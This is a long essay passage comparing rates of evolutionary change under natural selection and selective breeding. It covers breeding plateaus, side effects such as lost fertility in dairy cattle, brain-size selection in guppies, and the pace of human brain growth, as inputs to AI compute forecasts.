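The other three datasets measure how fast new species or genera appear, and their slopes range from −0.24 to −1.04. Across all six datasets, differences in the spread of time intervals explained 99.5% of the variation in how strongly rate and time were related. However, that figure comes from only six points and is dominated by the body-size data, without which it drops to 39%.

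De Lisle and Svensson wrote partly in reply to *Conceptual and empirical bridges between micro- and macroevolution* (Rolland, Henao-Diaz and colleagues, 2023), which noted that rates of change in DNA, in bodies and in the number of species all seem to speed up towards the present. This pattern might have a shared biological cause, a shared error, or both. One of several errors Rolland and colleagues suggest is a small mistake in dating, which inflates a rate much more when the interval is short. Possible biological causes include limits on how far a trait can go, selection that changes direction, and the loss of local differences when populations merge or die out.

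The slope is also poor evidence of the process that produced it. In De Lisle and Svensson's simulations, pure chance gave a slope of −0.5, and chance combined with selection towards a fixed best value gave −1. But selection towards a best value that wanders at random could look the same as pure chance. They recommend plotting the change itself against time, which avoids dividing by time. For vertebrate body size, that graph shows no build-up of change until the intervals exceed about 70,000 years.

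This last result matters most for comparisons with breeding, and it survives the criticism. Although the negative slope is nearly inevitable, vertebrates sampled 50,000 years apart could have differed more than those sampled a century apart, but they did not. Both sides of the dispute accept that change in body size hardly accumulates over most intervals, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn about its causes from the slope. Until this is settled, it is sensible to follow Stockwell, Hendry and Kinnison (2003), who advise judging a rate only against others measured over a similar interval.

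### Large steps and a low ceiling

Gingerich extended the lines on these graphs back to an interval of one generation to estimate *r*, the size of a single natural step. He got values from about 0.16 to 0.66 standard deviations across the groups of data and chose 0.2 as a conservative figure. By this estimate, a wild population changes about as much in one generation as a breeder's line does, and evolution looks slow in fossils only because steps in opposite directions cancel out.

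Pagel and colleagues reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, each with a trait influenced by between 100 and 5,000 positions in the genome. They took the trait's heritability, variation and supply of new mutations from measurements of real populations. The best value of the trait stayed fixed for 10,000 generations, then moved at a constant speed, as it might in a warming climate, until the population died out or had lasted another 240,000 generations.

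A population in this situation falls behind at first. The further behind it is, the more strongly selection favours the individuals nearest to the new best value, so the trait changes faster. If the trait can change as fast as the environment, the population follows at a constant distance. But the lag also causes deaths, and if the environment changes too fast, the population dies out before it can catch up.

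Only 5% of the simulated populations lasted to the end, changing at a median rate of about 0.031 standard deviations per generation. These survivors had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and adjusting for that reduced the rate to 0.019. A formula from earlier theory gave a similar limit of 0.022. The median rate across all populations was higher, at 0.056, but half of them were extinct within 141 generations. The simulation also overstated survival, because it restored every population to full size after each round of deaths. When Pagel and colleagues counted a population as lost once half of its members had died in one generation, the median survival time fell to 47 generations. They conclude that wild populations can mostly sustain no more than 2 to 4% of a standard deviation per generation.

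The two estimates are compatible because they describe different quantities. Gingerich's 0.2 is the size of a step in either direction, while Pagel and colleagues' 0.02 to 0.04 is a net rate in one direction. If a population moves 0.2 standard deviations in a random direction each generation, after 100 generations it will typically be 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations from where it started, which is a net rate of 0.02. So a population could take large steps every generation without exceeding the net rate that Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable.

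Gingerich's figure for natural steps is the less reliable of the two. His field and fossil data have slopes close to −1, so the total change between two samples is about the same at every interval. Extending the line back to one generation assigns all of that change to a single generation. The change could equally have built up over ten or fifty generations and then stopped, in which case the true steps are much smaller.

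Sampling error also creates apparent steps. If a biologist measures 30 animals in each of two years from a population that has not changed, the two means will differ by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. That is close to the median step of 0.23 in Gingerich's unselected control lines. Many of the natural steps may therefore be noise or temporary effects of food and weather.

The low ceiling has weaknesses too. Pagel and colleagues modelled a single trait and left out plasticity. They don't believe any species could keep up a rate of 0.02 for 240,000 generations, which would move it 4,800 standard deviations, or nearly 50 times the distance from shrew to whale. Their earlier figure of 0.0185 from field records agrees well with the model but rests on only 12 populations. Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch had earlier put the typical maximum at about 0.1, but possibly as low as 0.01, and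 Kopp and Matuszewski thought 0.1 was probably right as an upper limit. A ceiling between 0.02 and 0.1 seems reasonable for populations that have to survive without help.

### Great tits and early crops

Besides choosing the parents, a breeder protects her animals, keeps out other animals and sticks to one goal. Cases where people supplied only some of these conditions give an idea of what each contributes.

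On the Dutch island of Vlieland, biologists have followed great tits in nest boxes since 1955. The birds form a western and an eastern population, and until the mid-1990s the western females laid on average about one egg more than the eastern females. From 1996 to 2003, researchers selected against this difference. Every year they removed all the eggs of western females with larger-than-average first clutches and of eastern females with smaller-than-average first clutches. Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, used the birds' family tree to separate the genetic part of clutch size from the effects of age and surroundings. Only about 0.13 eggs of the original difference were genetic. Eight years of selection shifted the genetic difference by 0.36 eggs, reversing it.

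This was slow by a breeder's standards. If clutch size has a standard deviation of about two eggs and a generation takes two years, the difference between the two populations changed by about 0.18 standard deviations in four generations, or roughly 0.02 per generation for each population. That is at the bottom of Pagel and colleagues' sustainable range, even though people were choosing the parents. Several factors slowed the change. Keeping the better half is weaker selection than keeping the top fifth, as a breeder would. Males carry genes for clutch size but lay no eggs, so the researchers could select only half of the parents. Clutch size also has low heritability, and unselected birds kept arriving from elsewhere.

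Within eight years of the end of the experiment, the genetic difference it had produced was gone. Natural selection in those years was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Evans and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to immigration. They estimate, with wide uncertainty, that without immigrants the eastern birds would hardly have changed and the western birds would have continued towards smaller clutches. The original difference had still not returned two decades later.

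They also measured how much natural selection changed the population in years without egg removal. On average, only about 3% of the selection differential turned into genetic change from one year to the next, against an expected 11%. Leaving out new immigrants raised the figure to 8%. Each estimate is too imprecise to settle much on its own, but they suggest that part of a breeder's advantage comes from keeping immigrants out of the breeding population.

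In early farming, by contrast, people were always present but nobody was aiming at a goal. Wild cereals scatter their grain when it ripens. Farmers who harvest the grain still on the plant and sow some of it the next year favour plants that hold on to their grain, whether or not they intend to. In 2011 the geneticist Michael Purugganan and the archaeologist Dorian Fuller measured how quickly grain retention and grain size changed in 11 crop species, using remains from 60 archaeological sites. They found rates similar to, or lower than, those of wild species under natural selection, although researchers had generally assumed that domestication involved strong selection and fast evolution.

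The long intervals between archaeological samples could explain some of that slowness, because they lower any measured rate. Pollen from wild plants near the fields may also have diluted the farmers' selection, much as immigrants did on Vlieland. In any case, human involvement alone didn't make traits change as fast as they do under a breeder. The Illinois maize lines changed much faster because crop scientists measured the kernels and deliberately chose which plants to breed from in every generation.

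### The size of the gap

The ratio of directed to natural rates depends on the interval. Dividing a breeder's steady rate, *r*_d, by a natural rate that follows Gingerich's formula gives

$$k = \frac{r_d}{r_n \, I^{-m}} = \frac{r_d}{r_n} \, I^{m}$$

with *r*_n for the size of a natural step. If the steps are about equally large, as Gingerich thinks, the first factor is close to 1 and the ratio comes almost entirely from *I*^m. Breeding then has no advantage over a single generation. Against a random walk, it has a tenfold advantage after 100 generations and a thousandfold advantage after a million. Against back-and-forth change, the ratio equals the number of generations.

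The measured rates give a similar picture.

| Comparison | Directed rate | Natural rate | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, in either direction | 0.33 | 0.16–0.66 | 0.5–2 | about 0 |
| Living populations, more than 20 generations | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0185 | 5–22 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Simulated steady change | 0.1–0.4 | 0.02–0.04 | 2.5–20 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Fossils, 100 generations | 0.1–0.4 | 0.01 | 10–40 | 1.0–1.6 |
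| Fossils, a million generations | 0.1–0.4, if it could last | 0.000001 | 100,000–400,000 | 5.0–5.6 |

The middle three rows are the most trustworthy, because selection experiments have actually run for about that long. In those rows the gap is roughly one order of magnitude. In the first row, both rates are mostly noise. No selection experiment has run for the million generations in the last row. At 0.2 standard deviations per generation, a line selected for that long would have moved 200,000 standard deviations, or 2,000 times the distance from shrew to whale. The ratio in that row is so large because fossil lineages hardly changed, and it is not evidence that directed selection could have kept going.

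Comparing the number of generations needed to cover a fixed distance avoids this problem, and a discount on the evolution anchor depends on that number anyway. A breeder who changes a trait by 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations per generation needs 25 to 100 generations to move it 10 standard deviations, a distance several selection experiments have exceeded. A wild population changing steadily at 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation needs 250 to 500, so the breeder is 2.5 to 20 times as fast. A population that takes random steps of 0.2 standard deviations per generation typically needs about 2,500, which makes the breeder 25 to 100 times as fast. Over the 100 standard deviations from shrew to whale, the random walk takes about 250,000 generations. If the breeder could keep up her rate, she would need 250 to 1,000 generations and be 250 to 1,000 times as fast.

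The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how natural selection acted during the period the anchor counts. If it was already pushing a trait steadily in one direction, a breeder can change the trait about ten times faster, mainly by culling more strictly and then restoring the population. Pagel and colleagues found that few wild animal populations can recover from losing more than half their members in one generation, whereas long-term selection experiments routinely discard 80 to 95%. If natural selection kept changing direction, the breeder also avoids the generations that the population spent undoing earlier changes. The anchor includes the computation from those generations, so a directed search could in principle skip it. Measurements of body size can't show how many such generations there were in the lineage that led to human brains.

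## Where does directed selection stall or do damage?

The largest estimates of the speed-up over natural selection assume that breeders can keep up their pace for hundreds of generations. Some lines have responded to selection for a century. Others stopped responding within 30 generations, and some kept improving in the chosen trait while the animals' legs or fertility got worse. Whether a speed-up measured over a few dozen generations would last depends on why lines stop responding.

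A line may stop responding to selection because it runs out of useful genetic differences. Selection makes a useful variant more common until it is "fixed", meaning that every animal carries it and it no longer helps a breeder tell better animals from worse ones. Chance also eliminates variants, because a variant that only a few parents carry may not reach any of their offspring. A line can also stop responding while it still has plenty of variation, if the most extreme animals die young or fail to breed and natural selection cancels the breeder's choices. Some traits also have physical limits. A hen needs about a day to make an egg, so no breeder can get much more than one egg a day from her.

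### How far the original variation can take a line

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how much a breeder can gain from the variation present at the start. Lecture notes from the research institute ICTS (2024) give the argument in a few lines. A population with effective size *N*ₑ carries 2*N*ₑ copies of each gene. The next generation's copies are random draws from these, so chance removes an average fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of the genetic variance each time. If the selection pressure stays constant, the response is proportional to the variance that remains. A line that gains *R*₁ in the first generation therefore gains, in generation *t*,

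$$R_t = R_1\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^{t-1}$$

These gains form a geometric series, and adding them all up gives

$$R_{\text{total}} = 2N_e R_1$$

The response reaches half of its total when the bracket, raised to the power *t*, falls to one half. This takes about 2*N*ₑ × ln 2, or 1.4*N*ₑ, generations.

| Effective population size | Total gain, as a multiple of the first generation's | Generations to reach half of it | Gain after 50 generations, same multiple |
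|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 28 | 29 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 700 | 49 |

Over 50 generations, the larger population gains less than twice as much as the smaller one, but its eventual total gain is 25 times as large. If the first generation gains 0.3 standard deviations, as Yoo's bristle flies roughly did, the smaller population eventually gains 12 standard deviations and the larger one gains 300.

No line would reach 300, which is three times the distance from shrew to whale. The formula assumes so many genes that selection barely changes the frequency of any one variant. Barton and Paixão (2013), in *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, simulated a trait with 10,000 equally important genes. The formula predicted the total change well when up to about 30 individuals bred in each generation. For larger populations it predicted far too much change,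 because selection fixed nearly all the useful variants and left little to gain.

Dominance, in which one copy of a gene masks the other, can raise the total gain well above 2*N*ₑ times the first generation's gain, according to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966). Rare recessive variants, which have an effect only in animals with two copies, can delay the halfway point to 2*N*ₑ generations. So Robertson's result is a maximum for genes whose effects add up, and a rough guide for other genes.

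The theory has held up well against experiments. In 1990 Weber and Diggins collected selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies and divided each line's gain over 50 generations by its gain in the first generation. This ratio was higher in larger populations, much as the theory predicts. Barton and Paixão reproduce Weber and Diggins's graph and put the real gains 10 to 20% below the prediction. They suspect that a few genes of large effect caused the shortfall.

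The theory also implies that stricter culling can reduce the total response to selection. Suppose that two breeders each raise 400 animals per generation, and one keeps the best 5% (20 parents) while the other keeps the best 20% (80 parents). If effective size equals the number of parents, the stricter breeder makes progress almost 50% faster at first, but the other breeder's total gain overtakes hers after about 47 generations and ends up 2.7 times as large. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes the same conflict between short-term and long-term response. Animal breeders knew of this conflict by the 1960s, and some limited how many offspring they kept from their most extreme animals, according to *Impact of selection on effective population size*, a commentary on another of Robertson's papers.

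### Finding out why a line stopped

A plateau looks the same on a graph whatever its cause, but a breeder can investigate the cause by relaxing selection, which means letting the animals breed without regard to the trait, or by reversing it. If the trait slides back when she relaxes selection, natural selection was opposing the change. If the trait responds when she reverses selection, the line still has variation. If neither has any effect, the useful variation is probably gone. Groen Kennisnet's textbook chapter *Selection limits* applies the reversal test to chickens bred for low weight. If breeders can make the line heavier again through selection, the plateau was not caused by a lack of variation, and the smallest birds may have been unable to reproduce.

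In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, Roberts tested a heavy line and a light line with relaxed and reversed selection. The heavy line responded to neither, so its variation was effectively exhausted. The light line regained a little weight under relaxed selection and responded readily to reversed selection. Natural selection seems to have kept it from getting any lighter, since the smallest mice were more likely to die before he could weigh them. But under reversed selection the light line stalled well short of its original weight, so it had lost some variants for good.

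A line that seems exhausted can start changing again. One of the heavy lines stayed at an apparent limit for 20 generations and then grew sharply heavier, which Roberts attributed to a rare new combination of genes.

Results in fruit flies are similarly mixed. Bristle numbers in Yoo's lines fell once selection ended because some of the variants that added bristles also harmed the flies and had never become fixed. Weber's flight lines, which had much larger populations, kept nearly all of their gain when he relaxed selection after 65 and 85 generations. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, the resistant lines withstood alcohol for about 18 minutes after 25 generations and the sensitive lines for about 3, and ten more generations of selection barely changed either time.

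The timing of a plateau also helps identify its cause. After 23 generations, chance should have left Falconer's mice with about 70% of their original genetic variance, yet his large lines were already close to their limit. Chance was therefore not the main cause, which fits his explanation that a few genes had large effects.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (2019) describes mice bred for long shin bones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. The mice responded steadily to selection for 17 generations, and the researchers did not expect a limit until about generation 90. Mice from a similar founding stock, selected for running in a wheel or for building nests, had stalled at around generation 20 to 25, possibly because natural selection opposed the change. Such limits may be more common in behaviour than in body size. Careau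 et al. (2013) point out in *Quantitative genetics of a selection limit to behavioral evolution* that behavioural traits are generally more closely tied to survival and reproduction, and less heritable, than body measurements.

### Physical bounds

A physical limit bounds how far selection can raise egg laying. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008) reviews a comparison of a 1993 commercial flock with flocks kept without selection, one of them since 1950. Hens from the 1950 flock laid on 57% of days and the commercial hens on 73%. A hen that laid every day would produce only about 36% more eggs than the 1993 average.

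The best hens also become harder to identify near the bound. The heritability of egg production is above 30% early in the laying period, but only about 10% at its peak, when most hens lay on most days. Breeders got around this by improving other traits. The 1993 hens started laying four weeks earlier and their eggs were 13% heavier, so the total weight of eggs per day rose by 44%.

Sometimes the environment limits how far selection can change a trait. The flies in *Atmospheric Hypoxia Limits Selection for Large Body Size in Insects* became 11 to 17% heavier after 11 generations of selection for size, in normal air or with extra oxygen. Flies selected with about half the normal oxygen ended up no heavier than they began. They shrank at first and then slowly recovered, so selection probably still had some effect that the low oxygen masked.

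Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly improved since about 1950, and the record dates from 1973, even though estimates put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Nobody has found a convincing explanation. Hill considers weak selection by owners, a narrow founding stock, and a physical limit on speed, and finds a problem with each. He prefers the explanation that every new mutation makes horses slower, but calls it weak too. Trotting horses, by contrast, became about 5% faster over 20 years.

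### Lines that kept going

Many long experiments never reached a plateau. Besides the high-oil maize line, Hill describes Japanese quail that were still gaining weight after 97 generations and mice whose average litter grew from about 10 to 20 over 122 generations. The mouse gains came partly from selected animals that the breeders brought in from elsewhere.

The longest mouse selection experiment began in 1969 at Dummerstorf in Germany. In *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*, Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues (2022) sequenced the genomes of its five selected lines after more than 140 generations. Two lines have litters of more than 20 pups, double the control line's. One weighs almost three times as much as the controls, another has far more muscle, and the fifth runs three times as far on a treadmill. None of these gains has shrunk, although each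 selected line is now uniform at 57.5 to 81.5% of the variable sites in the genome, while the control line still varies at more than 75% of them.

Chance contributed to this loss along with selection. In 2011 the institute moved the mice to a new building and restarted each line from a limited number of animals, with only 19 breeding pairs for one of the high-fertility lines. Chance must have fixed many variants then. The institute has no genetic material from the founders, so Palma-Vera and colleagues could not separate the effects of selection from those of chance.

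The heaviest line kept getting heavier, but slowly. Its mice tripled in weight over some 170 generations. If weight varies by about 15% within a line, that is a gain of about 7 standard deviations, or 0.04 per generation on average. This is about a third of the rate in Falconer's large lines and no faster than Pagel and colleagues' ceiling for wild populations. Selection at Dummerstorf was mild, however, with parents coming from 45 to 90% of the litters in this line, so stricter selection might have been faster.

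New mutations probably explain much of the continued response. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even genetically uniform populations respond to selection after a delay. Hill describes one such experiment, in which researchers selected highly inbred mice for high and low weight. After 50 generations, the two lines differed by about 20% of the average weight. He estimates that mutation adds about 0.1% to heritability each generation.

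This supply sets a long-run speed that depends on population size. If mutation adds a variance of *V*ₘ per generation and chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of what is there, the two balance when the genetic variance is

$$V_A = 2N_e V_m$$

Suppose new mutations add variance each generation (*V*ₘ) equal to 0.1% of the environmental variance. With an effective population size of 20, heritability settles at about 0.04, and a breeder who keeps the top fifth gains about 0.05 standard deviations per generation. With an effective size of 500, heritability settles at 0.5 and the gain is 0.7 standard deviations. Both gains are optimistic, because selection also uses up variation and many mutations are harmful. Still, they suggest that a large line need not slow down as much as a small one.

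Commercial livestock have not run out of variation either. Hill reports that the usual estimate for the heritability of milk yield rose from about 25% in the 1950s to 35% or more, although better records explain some of the rise. A broiler line kept about 80% of the genetic diversity of the wild jungle fowl, and a layer line kept about 70%.

### What changes along with the chosen trait

Many genes affect several traits, so selection on one trait usually changes others. Breeders call this a correlated response. If they select on trait X with intensity *i*, trait Y changes by

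$$CR_Y = i \, r_G \, h_X h_Y$$

standard deviations per generation, where *h* is the square root of each trait's heritability and *r*_G is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genes affect both. Plausible values for milk yield and fertility are heritabilities of 0.35 and 0.04 and a correlation of −0.3. With a selection intensity of 1, milk yield rises by 0.35 standard deviations per generation and fertility falls by about 0.035. A tenth as fast is easy to miss for a few generations, but it adds up over decades.

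Dairy cattle became less fertile as breeders selected for milk. The average yield of American Holsteins rose from about 6,000 to 12,000 kg of milk over almost 50 years, and Hill attributes half of the increase to genetics. Fertility fell by about 1% a year. British cows also became thinner, took longer to come back into heat after calving and needed more inseminations per pregnancy. Breeders responded by giving more weight to fertility and health, which Hill expected to slow the gains in milk. The main American breeding index has included the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters since 2003, and the genetic decline in fertility has since stopped and partly reversed.

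Broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat, changed even more. Researchers have kept a flock without selection since 1957. At six weeks, on the same modern feed, males from that flock weighed 0.64 kg and commercial males from 2001 weighed 2.9 kg. Assuming again that weight varies by about 15%, the difference is about 10 standard deviations in 44 years, or about 0.2 per generation at one generation a year. Commercial breeding therefore matched the typical speed of laboratory selection over a similar number of generations.

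By six weeks, 3.6% of the modern birds had died, against 2.1% of the old ones. At equal weight, though, fewer modern birds had died, because they reach a given weight much sooner. Their leg health had been worsening until breeders began selecting for it too. The breeding company Aviagen later compared its 2005 lines with unselected lines dating from 1972 and found good legs in 75% of the modern birds and 68% of the old ones, although the modern birds weighed more than twice as much. Fast growth also strains the heart, and heart failure is a well-known cause of death in broilers. Farmers have to ration the feed of the parent birds, which otherwise become too heavy to breed well.

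Side effects depend on the trait selected. At Dummerstorf, selection for total weight produced obese mice, whereas selection for body protein produced lean, muscular ones. Palma-Vera and colleagues saw no obvious harm to health in any line except the obese one. Galow, Hadlich and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of genotype and exercise on hepatic gene expression*, found that the mice selected for treadmill performance had become smaller. Untrained mice from that line weighed about a fifth less than controls at ten weeks.

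Repairing or preventing damage slows progress on the main trait. If a breeder gives equal weight to *n* traits that vary independently, each improves 1/√*n* as fast as it would if selected alone. With four traits, each improves half as fast. Progress is slower still when improving one trait tends to worsen another.

### Which limits would apply to a computer search?

A search that breeds computer programs, or anything else a computer can copy and test, would escape several of these limits. It has no fixed gene pool, because the programmer can introduce new variation at any time, and it has no bodies to keep alive. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that when a wild population falls too far behind a changing environment, even its best-adapted animals reproduce poorly. A computer, by contrast, can make a thousand copies of the only program that works. As Barton and Paixão point out, it can also combine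 more than two parents and keep the best programs indefinitely, so a harmful change need not be permanent.

The cost of testing remains. Barton and Paixão asked how far a search can move a trait if it can afford to build and test only *C* individuals in total. They assumed that the trait is fully heritable and that all variation is present at the start. With a constant population size, the best plan is to keep the top 27% of each generation, and the total gain is

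$$R \approx 0.57\sqrt{C}$$

standard deviations. With 10,000 individuals, the search would test about 120 per generation for 82 generations and gain 57 standard deviations. Ten times that distance would need a hundred times as many individuals. The discount formula, by contrast, treats cost as proportional to distance, so it is too generous to any search that has to live off its starting variation. New variation can avoid the square-root penalty, but random changes also tend to make programs worse, so the programmer cannot add it without limit.

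Measurement can impose a limit much like the one on laying hens. If most candidates get nearly every question on a test right, the programmer can no longer tell from their scores which are better and needs a harder test. A narrow target also causes the same problems as in animals, and adding more goals to fix them slows progress towards each.

Loss of diversity affects a computer search directly. *Strategies to Assure Optimal Trade-Offs Among Competing Objectives for the Genetic Improvement of Soybean* (2021) simulated soybean breeding with different ways of choosing and crossing plants. When breeders crossed plants across the whole population, gains levelled off on average at 58% of the best the founders' genes could have produced. When they kept each family separate, gains levelled off at 16.5%, and half of that gain came within about two and a half cycles. Letting the families exchange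 plants raised the average to 58.5%.

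## What happens when selection is aimed at brains and learning?

Body weight and milk yield are relevant to AI forecasts only as stand-ins for intelligence. A few experimenters have selected animals for something closer to intelligence, either brain size or success at a learning task. These experiments are shorter than the long-running selection experiments on mice and maize, but they are the most direct evidence of how fast a breeder could make animals more intelligent.

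### Guppies bred for larger brains

Weighing a fish's brain requires killing the fish, so breeders selecting for larger brains must let the fish breed first, then choose among the offspring based on the parents' brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues did this with guppies descended from wild fish in Trinidad. They set up three groups of 75 pairs and weighed the parents' brains after breeding. Because larger fish have larger brains, they scored each parent on how far its brain weight was above or below the value expected for its length, then added the two scores for each pair. In each group, the offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. After that, they bred each line from the offspring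 of its 30 most extreme pairs.

The guppy lines diverged quickly in relative brain size. After two generations, they differed by 7.7% in males and 9.0% in females, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. In a small sample of fourth-generation males, the difference was 13.8%. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation it was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

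These percentages measure the difference between lines bred in opposite directions. If both lines changed equally fast, each changed by about 7% in five generations, or 1.4% per generation. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. If guppies vary as much, the rate is 0.14 standard deviations per generation, and if they vary half as much, it is 0.28. Either rate is ordinary for a selection experiment, so brain size seems to respond to selective breeding about as readily as body weight does.

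The response to selection relied on genetic variation that was already present. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* points out that all the replicates changed in the same direction within a few generations, which is very unlikely to have resulted from new mutations.

### Do larger brains learn better?

In the first tests, published by Kotrschal's group in 2013, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a task that required telling different numbers of symbols apart. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A later experiment on males gave it some support. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014),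 large-brained males learned the route through a maze to a female faster than small-brained ones.

A harder test had a mixed result. The experimenters trained 96 females from the seventh generation to choose one of two options for food, then repeatedly switched which option was rewarded. Some animals eventually work out the rule and change their choice after a single failure. Large-brained guppies learned and remembered better than small-brained ones, but they were no more likely to adopt this efficient strategy. The difference of about 15% in brain size seems to have improved an ability the fish already had without giving them a new one.

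Selection on the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, has given similarly uneven results in other guppy lines. In the third generation, males with a larger telencephalon showed more self-control than males with a smaller one. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* found no difference in learning between the female lines, but the females' telencephalons did not differ detectably in that generation either. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025), shoals from the large-telencephalon lines fled a model predator sooner but did not choose the safe route more often.

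### Rats, flies and wasps

Selecting directly on learning raises a different problem, because an animal can do well on a task for reasons other than learning. The psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats in the 1920s by how many wrong turns they took in a maze. By about the seventh generation, the scores of his "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines barely overlapped. But when Lloyd Searle tested descendants of both lines on a range of tasks in 1949, the dull rats matched or beat the bright ones on several. The bright rats were keener on food, and the dull rats were more easily frightened by the moving parts of the apparatus. In 1958 Cooper and Zubek reared both lines in either bare or enriched cages. The bright rats made about as many errors as the dull ones when both grew up in bare cages, and the dull rats nearly caught up when both grew up in enriched cages. Tryon had clearly changed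 his rats, but much of the change was specific to his maze and the way he kept them.

Experiments on fruit flies gave better evidence of a general improvement in learning. In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported letting flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later, they offered the flies both jellies without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. After about 15 generations, the flies reliably avoided the jelly that had been bitter. They also did better with flavours that had played no part in the selection, because they learned faster and remembered for longer. The improvement went beyond a dislike of particular fruits, although all the tests involved the same kind of association.

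Parasitic wasps responded about as quickly. The females lay their eggs in fly pupae, and experimenters trained them to associate yellow or blue with finding pupae, then bred from those that chose the right colour a day later. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports a significant improvement in all four selected lines within ten generations and no consistent change in the controls.

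Selection on learning can also fail. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025) reports that selecting fruit flies for how well they learned in a forked maze changed how they climbed but not their learning or memory. The maze score, like Weber's wind-tunnel score, depended on more than the ability it was meant to measure.

### What the extra ability costs

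The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood. Anthropologist Leslie Aiello proposed in 1995 that humans' smaller guts offset the energy their large brains use. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she warned against extending the guppy result to other species and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

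Later tests found further disadvantages in large-brained fish. Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, swapped single scales between fish and measured how strongly each fish rejected them. Small-brained fish had a stronger innate response, the body's general first defence, but large-brained fish did just as well in the adaptive response, which comes later and depends on previous exposure. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* found that large-brained fish neither ate more nor digested their food better to make up for their smaller guts, and that young large-brained females grew more slowly.

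Whether a larger brain is worth these drawbacks depends on the surroundings. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, experimenters put large-brained and small-brained guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish for five months. Large-brained females were 13.5% more likely to survive than small-brained females, but brain size made no difference to male survival. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier to spot.

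Selection for better learning had drawbacks too. Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from their high-learning lines survived less well than controls when they had to compete for scarce food, and Kawecki's group later found that the adults died about 15% sooner. Breeders could raise ability quickly in these flies and guppies because they fed the animals and did not make them compete for food.

### How fast human brains grew

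The human lineage is the natural case for comparison. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossil skulls covering 3.19 million years. Along his trend line, the volume of the braincase rises from about 375 to 1,410 cubic centimetres, or by a factor of 3.8. That is 13.3 standard deviations in about 127,600 generations of 25 years, and so

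$$\frac{13.3}{127{,}600} \approx 0.0001 \text{ haldanes}$$

Gingerich also inferred a typical single-generation step of 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as in living populations. If steps of that size had all gone in one direction, brains would have grown by 19,000 standard deviations. The inferred step depends heavily on how he grouped the fossils, falling to 0.009 when he averaged them in 100,000-year bins and to 0.003 when he smoothed those averages. Dating errors and differences between individual skulls could easily account for much of the 0.15 figure.

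Researchers agree less about how the rate of increase changed over time. Gingerich found little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another pause until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. But these phases depend on the width of the time bins, and with 50,000-year bins he could not distinguish the two periods of growth from random change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) also emphasises repeated pauses, both in single regions and across the Old World. By contrast, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) found growth within each species it analysed, and faster growth in the later ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also favours accelerating growth relative to body size. These findings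 are less contradictory than they seem, because a species' brain size can trend upward over its whole existence and still go a long time without change.

### How little selection this needed

In the 1970s the geneticist Russell Lande ran the breeder's equation backwards, to find the weakest selection that could explain a change in the fossil record. Dividing the response by the heritability gives the selection intensity. With Gingerich's long-term rate and a heritability of 0.5,

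$$i = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

Removing only the individuals with the smallest brains produces this intensity with the fewest removals, about one in 20,000 per generation. By comparison, a breeder who keeps the top fifth removes four in five.

Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, applied Lande's equation in another form. They divided the proportional change in brain size per generation by 0.009, a measure of its heritable variation, to get the percentage gain in offspring that a 1% larger brain would need to bring. Over 40,000 generations they got 0.01. That seems to be ten times too high. In their calculation for single-generation steps, they first converted standard deviations into percentages, and the same conversion here gives about 0.001. Both values are far below estimates of selection in wild populations, which average about 0.3.

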